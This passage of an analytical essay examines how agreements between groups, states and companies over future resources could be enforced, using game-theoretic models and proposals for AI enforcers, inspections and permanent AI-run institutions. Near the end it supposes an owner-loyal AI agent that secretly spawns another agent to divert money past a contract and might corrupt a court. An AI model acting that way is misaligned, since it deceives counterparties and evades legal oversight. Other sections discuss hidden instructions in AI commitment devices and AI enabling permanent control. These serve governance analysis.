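If the parties carry out a reflection procedure only once, a party that would do better by leaving has no future insurance to lose, so caring about the future gives it no reason to stay. Adding a fixed number of rounds doesn't help. In the last round, nobody has a reason to give anything up for the others, so a promise to do so can't reward anyone for giving something up in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

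Repetition helps an unenforced agreement last only if the parties face separate decisions whose winners are likely to differ. Carrying out one verdict in a hundred instalments, such as by settling one region of space after another, doesn't help if the same moral view governs every region, because the same group loses every time. In the two-group example, the loser gets 0.3 under the agreement and 0.4 without it. With a hundred instalments, the loser does slightly worse in each than it would without the agreement, so it still has reason to leave at the first.

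Other dealings between the groups can take the place of later rounds. If A and B trade with C, and would stop if C broke its promise, C's fallback is lower than it would otherwise be. In the two-group example, a loss worth just over 0.1 is enough to keep the loser in the agreement. This protection can disappear if C becomes self-sufficient. (Great powers might try to balance each other's growth step by step, which raises further problems when one of them could win outright.)

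### Setting the compensation in advance

The two groups could also change what the verdict gives them. The original terms gave 0.9 to the winner and 0.3 to the loser. Suppose the groups agree, before anyone knows the outcome, that the winner will transfer resources worth 0.15 to the loser. The winner now gets 0.75 and the loser 0.45. Each group still expects 0.6 when it signs. Even a group that is certain to lose gets more than its fallback of 0.4, so neither has reason to leave, whatever the forecast.

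If the groups set the payment in advance, they don't have to bargain over it after the forecast or strengthen their fallback options to prepare for that bargaining.

A floor can also handle unequal fallbacks, such as 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. If the winner gets 0.75 and the loser gets 0.45, A would still leave after losing. If the winner gets 0.7 and the loser gets 0.5, A has no reason to leave, and the same terms apply to both groups. The floor has to be high enough for the group with the best fallback, and every group then benefits from it. This works until some group's fallback rises above 0.6, the average of the two payoffs. That group then needs more than the average, and the others have to accept less.

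| Winner gets | Loser gets | Highest fallback at which a certain loser stays | Difference the verdict makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The bottom row is the safest and matches the equal division that Binmore's argument recommends. But it gives neither group a self-interested reason to care which side the inquiry favours. Groups that want a moral inquiry to guide the future have to let it affect what happens, and every increase in the floor reduces that effect. They should probably set the floor somewhat above the highest fallback they expect, to allow for mistakes and for fallbacks that grow, and leave the rest to the verdict.

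These terms hold without later rounds because the winner is assumed to need the loser's help to carry out the verdict. In the two-group example, the 0.9 exists only if both groups carry out the verdict together, and a winner that refuses to pay ends up with 0.4 when the loser leaves. If the winner could carry out the verdict alone, the loser would have little reason to trust its promise to pay. The insurance example has this problem, because the lucky party already has its 100 units and can keep them without paying.

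Even when the groups need each other, it matters whether payment or cooperation comes first. If the winner pays the whole 0.15 first, the loser can take it and leave with 0.55. If the loser cooperates fully first, the winner no longer has a reason to pay. The groups can reduce the problem by dividing the payment and the work into small steps and exchanging them one at a time. With ten equal steps, a group that pays first risks losing only 0.015 at a time.

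### Do the groups' values allow it?

The transfer requires that the winner can give up something the loser wants, and that both value it about equally. Whether this is true depends on what the groups value. Suppose two groups can either let the winner of the inquiry take all the resources or divide them equally. The table compares three ways of scoring a share *r*, where 1 means all the resources.

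| Score for a share *r* | Value of half | Value of an even chance of everything or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| √*r* (extra resources matter less and less) | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| *r* (every unit matters equally) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *r*<sup>2</sup> (most of the value needs most of the resources) | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Groups in the top row should be happy to guarantee each other a large share. For those in the middle row, a guarantee protects the agreement without lowering their expected value. Those in the bottom row would lose half their expected value by dividing the resources, and with a fallback of 0.4 they would refuse.

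But groups can often do better than dividing things up. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes exchanges that are possible because people have different moral views. Suppose one person cares most about animals and another about poverty. The first gives money to a charity for the poor, and in return the second stops eating meat. Each thinks the world is better for it. Ord points out that each has to trust that the other will keep the promise and wasn't already planning to do what they promised. A continuing exchange largely solves the problem of broken promises, because each can stop as soon as the other does.

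Forethought calls two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society of beings who are both very happy and very wise. Groups may also want different places, or want things at different times. A minority that cares about the welfare of digital minds could offer a largely indifferent majority something in return for treating those minds well, if doing so takes few resources. In such cases C might lose the inquiry and still get most of what it wants.

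The prospects are worse when groups value every extra unit of resources equally and each has its own very specific idea of how best to use them. A compromise may then achieve little more than if each group had kept its own share. Similar views can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, because nothing counts as worshipping both gods at once.

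Differences in attitude to risk can also give both sides a reason to agree on a floor. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the total turns out to be large and 10 if it is small, with equal chances. Annie values every unit equally, while Bob values each tenfold increase equally. Bob promises Annie 30 of his units if the total is large, and she promises him 8 of hers if it is small. Her average rises from 55 to 66. For Bob, the gamble used to be as good as a guaranteed 31.6 units and is now as good as 35.5. A moral group that doesn't mind risk could likewise protect more cautious groups against bad outcomes in return for a larger share of good ones. But Annie has to give Bob 8 units when she has only 10, so he can't count on her to do it without an enforcer or further dealings between them.

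A floor also doesn't help a group that objects to what the winner does with its own share. If C believes that A is creating beings who suffer, giving C more resources does nothing for those beings unless C can pay A to stop. This gives A a reason to threaten harm for payment. Forethought worries that people could use such threats to extort resources, and that carrying them out could destroy much of the future's value. A floor that the groups set without knowing the outcome and apply equally to everyone is less open to extortion than payments to whichever group makes the most alarming demand, but a group can still threaten harm outside the agreement.

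### Do people keep promises they made in ignorance?

The argument so far assumes that parties leave an agreement whenever they gain by leaving. Real people may keep agreements more often than that, or less often. Binmore doubts that people have any built-in commitment to keep agreements, and points out that nearly all laboratory subjects end up defecting after playing the prisoner's dilemma for money about ten times. In the usual version of that experiment, though, the players don't make an agreement first.

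*The Social Contract in the Laboratory* (Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi, 2015) tested agreements that people made before they knew their positions. In its "exclusion game", three members of a group of four decide how much of a sum of money to take for themselves, and the fourth has no say and gets whatever is left. Some groups just played the game. Others first voted on a rule for dividing the money, without knowing which member would be the powerless fourth, and the three deciders were free to break the rule afterwards. Agreeing on a rule made fair behaviour more common. Deciders' choices also tended to match what they expected the other deciders to do.

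This is some evidence that an impartial agreement can influence people who could profit by ignoring it. Here those people are the ones who turned out to be in a strong position, like a winner who must pay compensation under the agreement. The link with expectations is less reassuring, because if C's temptation to leave becomes public knowledge, A and B may stop expecting C to stay and prepare to leave themselves.

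*Risk Sharing, Commitment, and Information* (Barr and Genicot, 2008) reports an experiment closer to the insurance example, with nearly 700 people in 23 villages in Zimbabwe. Villagers chose among gambles for money, some safer than others, and could join groups that pooled their winnings and shared them equally. In one version, members couldn't leave after joining. In the other two, they could leave after seeing their own winnings, openly in one and secretly in the other.

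People shared more risk when they couldn't leave, as the theory of limited commitment predicts. They shared less when leaving was public than when it was secret, which is harder to explain, because fear of disapproval would presumably keep members in and make the groups more attractive. Perhaps some villagers avoided joining because they didn't want to have to choose between paying and offending a neighbour. Publicity can therefore discourage people from signing an agreement even if it would help keep them in it.

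In both experiments, people played over a short time for modest sums of money rather than for moral convictions. Someone who gives up a day's winnings to keep a promise might not give up the future of their religion. But people sometimes accept large personal losses for their principles, and keeping promises is one such principle. The Zimbabwean villagers also knew each other and would go on living together, so even a single game was part of a much longer relationship.

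Results about individuals also may not apply to agreements between groups. If each of three parties has an 80% chance of keeping its word, and their decisions are independent, all three will do so only about 51% of the time. A group's leaders may feel bound by a promise they made, but they answer to members who didn't make it and who may replace them once the forecast is out.

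## Could anything hold a party strong enough to win alone?

In the examples so far, the groups have needed each other to carry out the verdict, so a winner could compensate a loser for staying. Suppose instead that group A gains a decisive strategic advantage and can impose its own values on everyone without B's help.

In the two-group example, this means raising A's fallback from 0.4 to, say, 0.8. Under the original terms, A gets 0.9 if it wins the inquiry and 0.3 if it loses. It expects 0.6, so it leaves before anyone has made a forecast. The terms that protected losers are even less able to keep A in the agreement. They give the winner 0.75 and the loser 0.45, so A does better by leaving even if it is certain to win.

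The groups can still agree if A is already this strong when they negotiate. Suppose B's fallback has fallen to 0.1 and A's is 0.8, while together they can get 1.2. They could give A 0.95 if it wins and 0.85 if it loses, leaving B with 0.25 or 0.35. Both do better than they would alone, though the inquiry's result now changes each group's share by only 0.1. An agreement is harder to protect if A becomes strong after signing it.

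### Why a rising party's promise is worth little

Suppose both fallbacks are 0.4 today, and everyone knows that next year A's will be 0.8 and B's 0.1. A promises to keep to the terms of 0.75 for itself and 0.45 for B, but next year it can threaten to leave, and B will then accept anything better than 0.1. B can foresee this, so if breaking with A now would settle matters for good, B may prefer to do so while the two are evenly matched, leaving each with 0.4. A would gladly have guaranteed B 0.45, but it has no way today to bind itself to honour that guarantee next year.

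The political scientist Fearon described this as a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). The states in his model know each other's strength and motives, and both want to avoid the losses of war. The weakening state attacks anyway to avoid the terms it would later have to accept in peacetime, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack. Fearon thinks this helps explain 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, where it was in conflict with Germany's ally Austria. But nobody would have believed the promise, because a stronger Russia would have had reason to push further.

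The economist Daron Acemoglu made a more general version of the argument in 2003. The political Coase theorem holds that if people could bargain freely and rely on one another's promises, they would agree on policies that left nobody worse off than necessary, whoever held power. Acemoglu argued that it fails because people in power would have to enforce promises against themselves. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, supports his argument. Participants reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if only some of them had those ways, and even if using them meant giving up power.

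In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that a shift in power can break an agreement if it is large compared with what the parties save by not fighting. Suppose two states share an income of 100 a year, and either can fight for all of it, but war permanently destroys a fifth. The odds are even this year, so fighting now is worth 40 a year to B. Next year A's chance of winning will rise to 90%. Fighting will then be worth 72 a year to A, so A will accept no less, leaving B at most 28. Even if A hands over the whole 100 this year, B gains only 60 once and loses 12 in every later year, compared with fighting now. B therefore fights now if its discount factor is above 5/6.

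If both states are very patient, B fights when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the increase in A's chance of winning and *d* is the share of income that war destroys.

| Share of income that war destroys | B fights if A's chance will rise by more than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 30% | 43 points |
| 50% | no rise is large enough |

The agreement is therefore safer when a war would be very destructive than when it would be quick and do little damage. That is a bad sign for agreements about advanced AI, which might let one side disable the other with little damage to anything else. A slower shift in power also makes the agreement safer, because it gives A more years to compensate B. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that AI systems that think much faster than people could also speed up wars and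 changes in power. An online essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state builds superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war.

Better information doesn't solve the problem. In Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain made concessions to Germany while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and went to war after becoming more confident that it could not accept his demands. Similarly, B breaks with A because it has a good forecast of A's growth, and A may agree with the whole forecast.

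### Giving up strength in advance

If A's future strength is the problem, A could give some of it up now. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, points out that most models let states bargain over territory but not over weapons. His basic model includes both, so each offer divides the territory and the resources that would decide the next war. In this model the states never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would have been.

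In the two-group example, A could share enough of its new technology with B that next year's fallbacks are 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. Terms of 0.7 for the winner and 0.5 for the loser would then hold. A expects 0.6 from these terms but only 0.4 if B breaks with it today, so A has a selfish reason to limit itself.

States have made bargains like this. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba before they could change the balance of power, and in 1987 it agreed with the United States to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles. Fearon mentions an older custom in which a European state that gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains. But such concessions don't always come in time. Chadefaux notes that France pulled its troops back ten kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914, and the two countries were at war within days.

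Chadefaux also explains why states may fail to reach these bargains. What gives a state power may also have other uses. This is a serious difficulty with AI, because the computers that could win a war could also cure diseases, earn money and run the moral inquiry itself. If A gives them up, everyone may lose those benefits. A concession that makes A safe for B may also leave A exposed to a rival outside the agreement. Bargaining can also fail because of domestic politics, or because one side cares more about the future than the other.

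Giving up strength can also leave a party vulnerable. In the 1990s Ukraine surrendered the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances, which Russia has since violated. This was the opposite of what Chadefaux recommends, because Ukraine was the weaker side. Giving up power helps hold an agreement together only if the party that does so might otherwise become too strong.

### Growing in step

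In its March 2026 essay on early deals, Forethought proposes several ways to enforce an agreement between great powers to share future resources. One is for the parties to grow in proportion, so that neither gains a decisive advantage. If one grows too fast or starts taking more than its share, the other retaliates.

This turns one large agreement into a repeated one, in which patient parties can keep cooperating because each expects to need the other later. But that reasoning fails if a single betrayal can be final. Fearon compares the parties to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Both prefer peace to a gunfight, but a dead man can't retaliate, so how often they expect to meet makes no difference.

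The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much this matters. Players got 2 each per round by cooperating, a lone defector got 3, and both got 1 once cooperation had ended. Now suppose that a defection has a probability *e* of eliminating the other player, which leaves the defector with 3 in every later round. Cooperation lasts only if

*δ*(1 − *e*) ≥ 1/2,

where *δ* is the discount factor.

| Chance that a betrayal is decisive | Lowest discount factor at which cooperation lasts |
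|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
| 50% or more | none |

Beyond 50%, a patient player has as much reason to betray as an impatient one, because the prize also lasts forever.

The parties therefore have to keep each other's growth within narrow limits and detect any breach in time. The SALT and START treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, relied on satellites and on-site inspections. Missile silos were hard to hide because they are large and take a long time to build. Suppose two parties agree to double their AI capability every six months, but one secretly doubles its own every four. With annual inspections, the cheat could be twice as capable as the other before anyone noticed, while inspections every three months would catch it with a lead of about 19%. If growth were twelve times slower, its lead after a full year would be only about 6%. Inspectors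 therefore have to work faster as AI progress speeds up. Forethought worries that a party could amass the decisive technologies in secret.

Keeping each side vulnerable to the other may help. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles so that neither superpower could attack and expect to escape retaliation. Forethought suggests that rival powers could similarly keep a way of disabling each other's AI capabilities, though using it would mean losing their own. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, proposed by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025, is one version of this idea.

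But this kind of vulnerability can also reward whoever strikes first. Suppose A would win with 70% probability if it struck first and 30% if B did, and each side would suffer losses from war worth 15% of what is at stake. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 70 − 15 = 55% of the total, and B will keep it only if A gets at most 30 + 15 = 45%. No division satisfies both, even though both would avoid these losses by not fighting. If the losses were 25% each instead, any division that gave A between 45% and 55% would keep the peace. Each side therefore has to be able to retaliate after a surprise attack, which is harder to arrange if AI can disable a rival's systems all at once.

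### Agreements for a limited time

Forethought also proposes an agreement that expires after about 20 years, which limits what the parties can give away by mistake. They may not know how their own values and ways of making decisions will change, especially if the people in charge don't fully trust or understand the AI systems that advise them.

The parties would have less to inspect, since they could check how each party used the listed resources without predicting the rest of history. They would still have to watch whether any party was building up strength before the expiry date.

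The first agreement may also cover very little. If each 20-year term has ten times the resources of the one before, the first of three terms covers 1/111 of the total, or less than 1%. B would have secured its share of that fraction and, if A is the rising party, would have to negotiate the rest from a weaker position.

### AI systems that bind their own builders

People who threaten retaliation may not carry it out, because once the other side has broken the agreement, retaliating can hurt both sides and deter nobody. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand so that it could respond with nuclear weapons even if an attack had killed its leaders. Forethought imagines a subtler version, in which AI systems have the authority to respond proportionately to each breach.

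A party could also install AI systems that would damage it if it broke the agreement. Suppose A has a fallback of 0.8 but expects only 0.45 from staying, because a forecast shows that it will lose the inquiry under the cushioned terms. The systems would keep A in the agreement if they reduced its fallback by more than 0.35. But if A thinks it has a 30% chance of disabling them, the reduction has to be more than 0.5. If A thinks that chance is above 56%, it will leave even if it would lose everything by failing to disable them.

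A's partners therefore need to know whether the device works as promised. Forethought proposes that the parties inspect each other's systems, but monitoring would still be a problem, because B would have to look for a hidden instruction that stops the device from responding to A's breach, rather than for hidden weapons. A also has reason to limit what B's inspectors can see, because fully understanding the device might help B attack it. Ways of proving compliance without revealing such secrets would help a great deal, but Forethought says that neither these nor AI-based self-commitment is workable today.

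The device could also make mistakes. If it has a 1% chance each year of detecting a breach that didn't happen, the chance of at least one false alarm over a century is about 63%. A's engineers could reduce the harm by giving someone the power to cancel the punishment, but A could then pressure that person after a real breach.

### A jointly built enforcer

The parties could instead build an enforcer that is independent of both. In Forethought's example, the United States and China create an impartial military, controlled by AI systems, that enforces the agreement and otherwise keeps order. Nobody has built such a world police force, partly because every state would want to capture it. Forethought hopes AI systems would be harder to corrupt than human officers, since the two countries could design them together and check that nobody had tampered with them.

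The larger the enforcer's force, the more dangerous its capture would be. Suppose A has 60 units of military strength and B has 40. To defeat A alone, the enforcer needs more than 60. If A captured that force, it would have more than 120 units against B's 40, and its advantage would grow from 1.5:1 to more than 3:1. An enforcer with just over 20 units could also stop A if B fought alongside it, and capturing this smaller force would give A an advantage of about 2:1. The smaller force is therefore safer, but it protects B only while B keeps most of its own strength.

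An enforcer must also keep up with the parties as they grow stronger. If A doubles its strength and the enforcer does not, the enforcer may no longer be able to defeat A. The agreement would have to give the enforcer a steady share of each party's new technology, and A would have to hand over its share just when it had the most reason to withhold it.

The parties would have to inspect the enforcer's design, its training and every later change for as long as it exists. Designing it jointly helps because each side can object to anything it doesn't understand. But it also means both sides could overlook the same error, and an error in an armed system could be worse than the breach the system was meant to prevent.

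### Making it hard to leave

Forethought's remaining proposal is that the parties merge some of their functions, so that each comes to rely on the other. Early members of what became the European Union gradually combined their trade policies and much of their regulation, and many later adopted a common currency. They did so partly to make another war unthinkable. They began with coal and steel, which Chadefaux cites as an example of pooling resources to prevent shifts in power. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib proposed in 2025 that great powers develop frontier AI jointly instead of racing for it.

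Merging lowers A's fallback. If A designs the AI systems but only B makes the chips they run on, A can't take the whole operation with it when it leaves. Its fallback might then be 0.45 instead of 0.8, and the 0.75 and 0.45 terms would keep A in the agreement. Nobody would have to carry out a threat, since A would lose the chips by leaving.

The protection lasts only until A can replace what it gets from B. If A could build its own chip factories in five years, B is protected for only those five years, and it needs to know whether A is building factories in secret. If B closes its own AI laboratories before A depends on B's chips, B weakens its fallback before it gains this protection. Countries can also leave even a deep union, as Britain did when it left the EU in 2020, though leaving may harm them.

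Forethought is unsure whether any of these mechanisms would hold a great power to a deal, but is more hopeful than not. The parties could combine several of them, and a deal doesn't have to be certain to hold to be worth signing. In Forethought's great-power example, an even split has a utility of about 3.7, while racing at even odds has an expected utility of 2. Even if a country would get 0 when betrayed, it does better by signing than by racing if it thinks the deal is at least 54% likely to hold. That figure assumes the country is very averse to risk.

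### When the strong party is a company

Some parties to an agreement may be companies. Companies are subject to a government, so in principle a court could make even the strongest one keep the agreement. This would work only if the law recognised the agreement and the company's AI systems obeyed it.

An agreement about future resources may fail on the first count. People usually secure a large private bet by depositing money with a trusted third party, but nobody can deposit a windfall that doesn't exist yet. According to Forethought, courts in most common-law countries generally won't enforce a transfer of income expected from a contract that hasn't been made. This is less of a problem if governments auction the new resources, as they have auctioned radio frequencies, because the parties can then stake money they already have. But if a government gives every citizen a claim on distant stars,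 and these claims become most of the world's wealth, a bet staked in today's money will be tiny by comparison. If nobody can own the resources, the parties can only trade political influence over their use, and most democracies forbid people to sell their votes.

AI agents loyal only to their owners could also make agreements harder to enforce. A company acts only through its agents, and today those agents are people, who may refuse to break the law for their employer. An AI agent that cares only about its owner's interests has no scruples about breaking it. Suppose companies X and Y are both close to building very powerful AI. They agree to share the profits and meet common safety standards, so that neither has to race. Y then uses an AI agent whose goal is to make Y's shareholders as rich as possible. The agent could secretly create another agent that earns money and sends it straight to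 the shareholders. The money never passes through Y's accounts, so X has little chance of recovering it. Y's agent might also corrupt the court that hears X's complaint.

Y's directors may have signed in good faith and ordered none of this. X still has reason to refuse the deal beforehand, because it can't tell what Y's agents will do. So an AI system that serves its owner perfectly can make the owner's promises less believable.

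One remedy is for companies X and Y to agree to use only AI systems trained to follow the law, and to instruct those systems to treat the agreement as binding on the systems themselves. A neutral inspector who promised to keep trade secrets could check how each company trained its systems. The companies could also agree not to use an AI system in a dispute unless both had equal access to it, so that neither could overwhelm the other with better AI lawyers.

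These terms would make it much harder for Y to cheat through its agents, but they depend on a law that both companies accept and a court that neither controls. A company strong enough to win alone might be able to change the law or ignore the court. Rival states have no common court, so they would have to write the agreement into their AI systems and inspect each other's.

### Could AI make an institution permanent?

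Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could make an institution stable for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They do not predict that anyone will use it this way.

A written constitution is an imperfect record of an institution's goals, because it leaves a lot unsaid and its authors can't explain a clause after they die. A future institution could instead store whole AI minds that understood its purpose and could answer questions about new cases. To protect a stored mind from errors, it could keep several copies and use the version that most of them share. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of containing an error at a given point, the chance that most copies are wrong at that point is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. Keeping copies in many places would also protect against a local disaster.

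The institution would then have to keep acting on those goals. Human officials die, and their successors may want something else, but AI officials would not age, and the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier, well-tested state. In a difficult case, it could take a majority vote among many copies with slightly different experience, or consult an original version that had had no chance to change. Finally, the institution would have to resist attack. If it began with uncontested military and economic power, it could watch potential rivals and stop them from building weapons of mass destruction.

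All this rests on large assumptions. AI must be able to do every job at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Its makers must be able to give it the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. And most of the world's economic and military powers must agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. The three authors are confident about storing information and resisting attack, but less confident about keeping an AI system's values from drifting. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside any encounter with alien civilisations.

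Forethought's 2023 essay suggests that parties with different values could solve commitment problems by designing AI systems that represent a compromise between them and giving those systems enough power to enforce it. But the parties would have to do this while they still need one another's consent, because once A can win alone, it has little reason to help build an institution that could stop it. A could also use the same methods to make its own victory permanent, perhaps more easily, since it would not have to negotiate the systems' goals with anyone.

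AI would also remove a restraint that the powerful have always faced. Rulers have needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or join a revolt. If AI systems operate the weapons and obey whoever controls them, a ruler no longer has to persuade armed people to cooperate. A could then ignore a constitution without worrying that its own army would object.

### Who could correct the enforcer?

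An enforcer that could hold A to the agreement would be stronger than anyone else, including parties with good reasons to resist it. Suppose the enforcer is carrying out the verdict of a moral inquiry, and B discovers that the deliberators relied on a false claim. If the enforcer treats every attempt to stop it as a breach, B can't correct the mistake.

A stable institution may even prevent anyone from finding such mistakes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that new arguments could change an AI system's values in ways its designers didn't want. A very cautious institution could prevent any reasoning that might do this. That would preserve the agreement but halt philosophy, including any moral inquiry the agreement was meant to protect.

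They also suggest a better design, in which the institution resists every source of change except those the parties have endorsed, such as a vote or the results of moral reflection. The parties might also make it secure for only a few decades at first, then extend it as they grew more confident of their values. For A and B, the enforcer would protect the inquiry, each group's promised share and the right to raise objections, and would leave the verdict open for as long as possible.

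Someone must then decide whether a proposed change comes from an endorsed source, and whoever decides controls the enforcer. The parties could divide this power among several people or institutions. Suppose five independent keyholders can change the enforcer's instructions if enough of them agree. Each has a 10% chance of falling under A's control and, separately, a 70% chance of recognising a serious fault when there is one.

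| Keyholders who must agree | Chance that A controls enough of them | Chance that enough of them recognise a real fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 17% |

Requiring three of the five keyholders to agree is vulnerable to A, the party the enforcer exists to restrain. A will use its money and its AI systems to try to control the keyholders. If it can raise its chance of controlling each one to 50%, it has an even chance of controlling at least three. Requiring all five to agree would cut that chance to about 3%, but the keyholders would then correct a serious fault only about one time in six.
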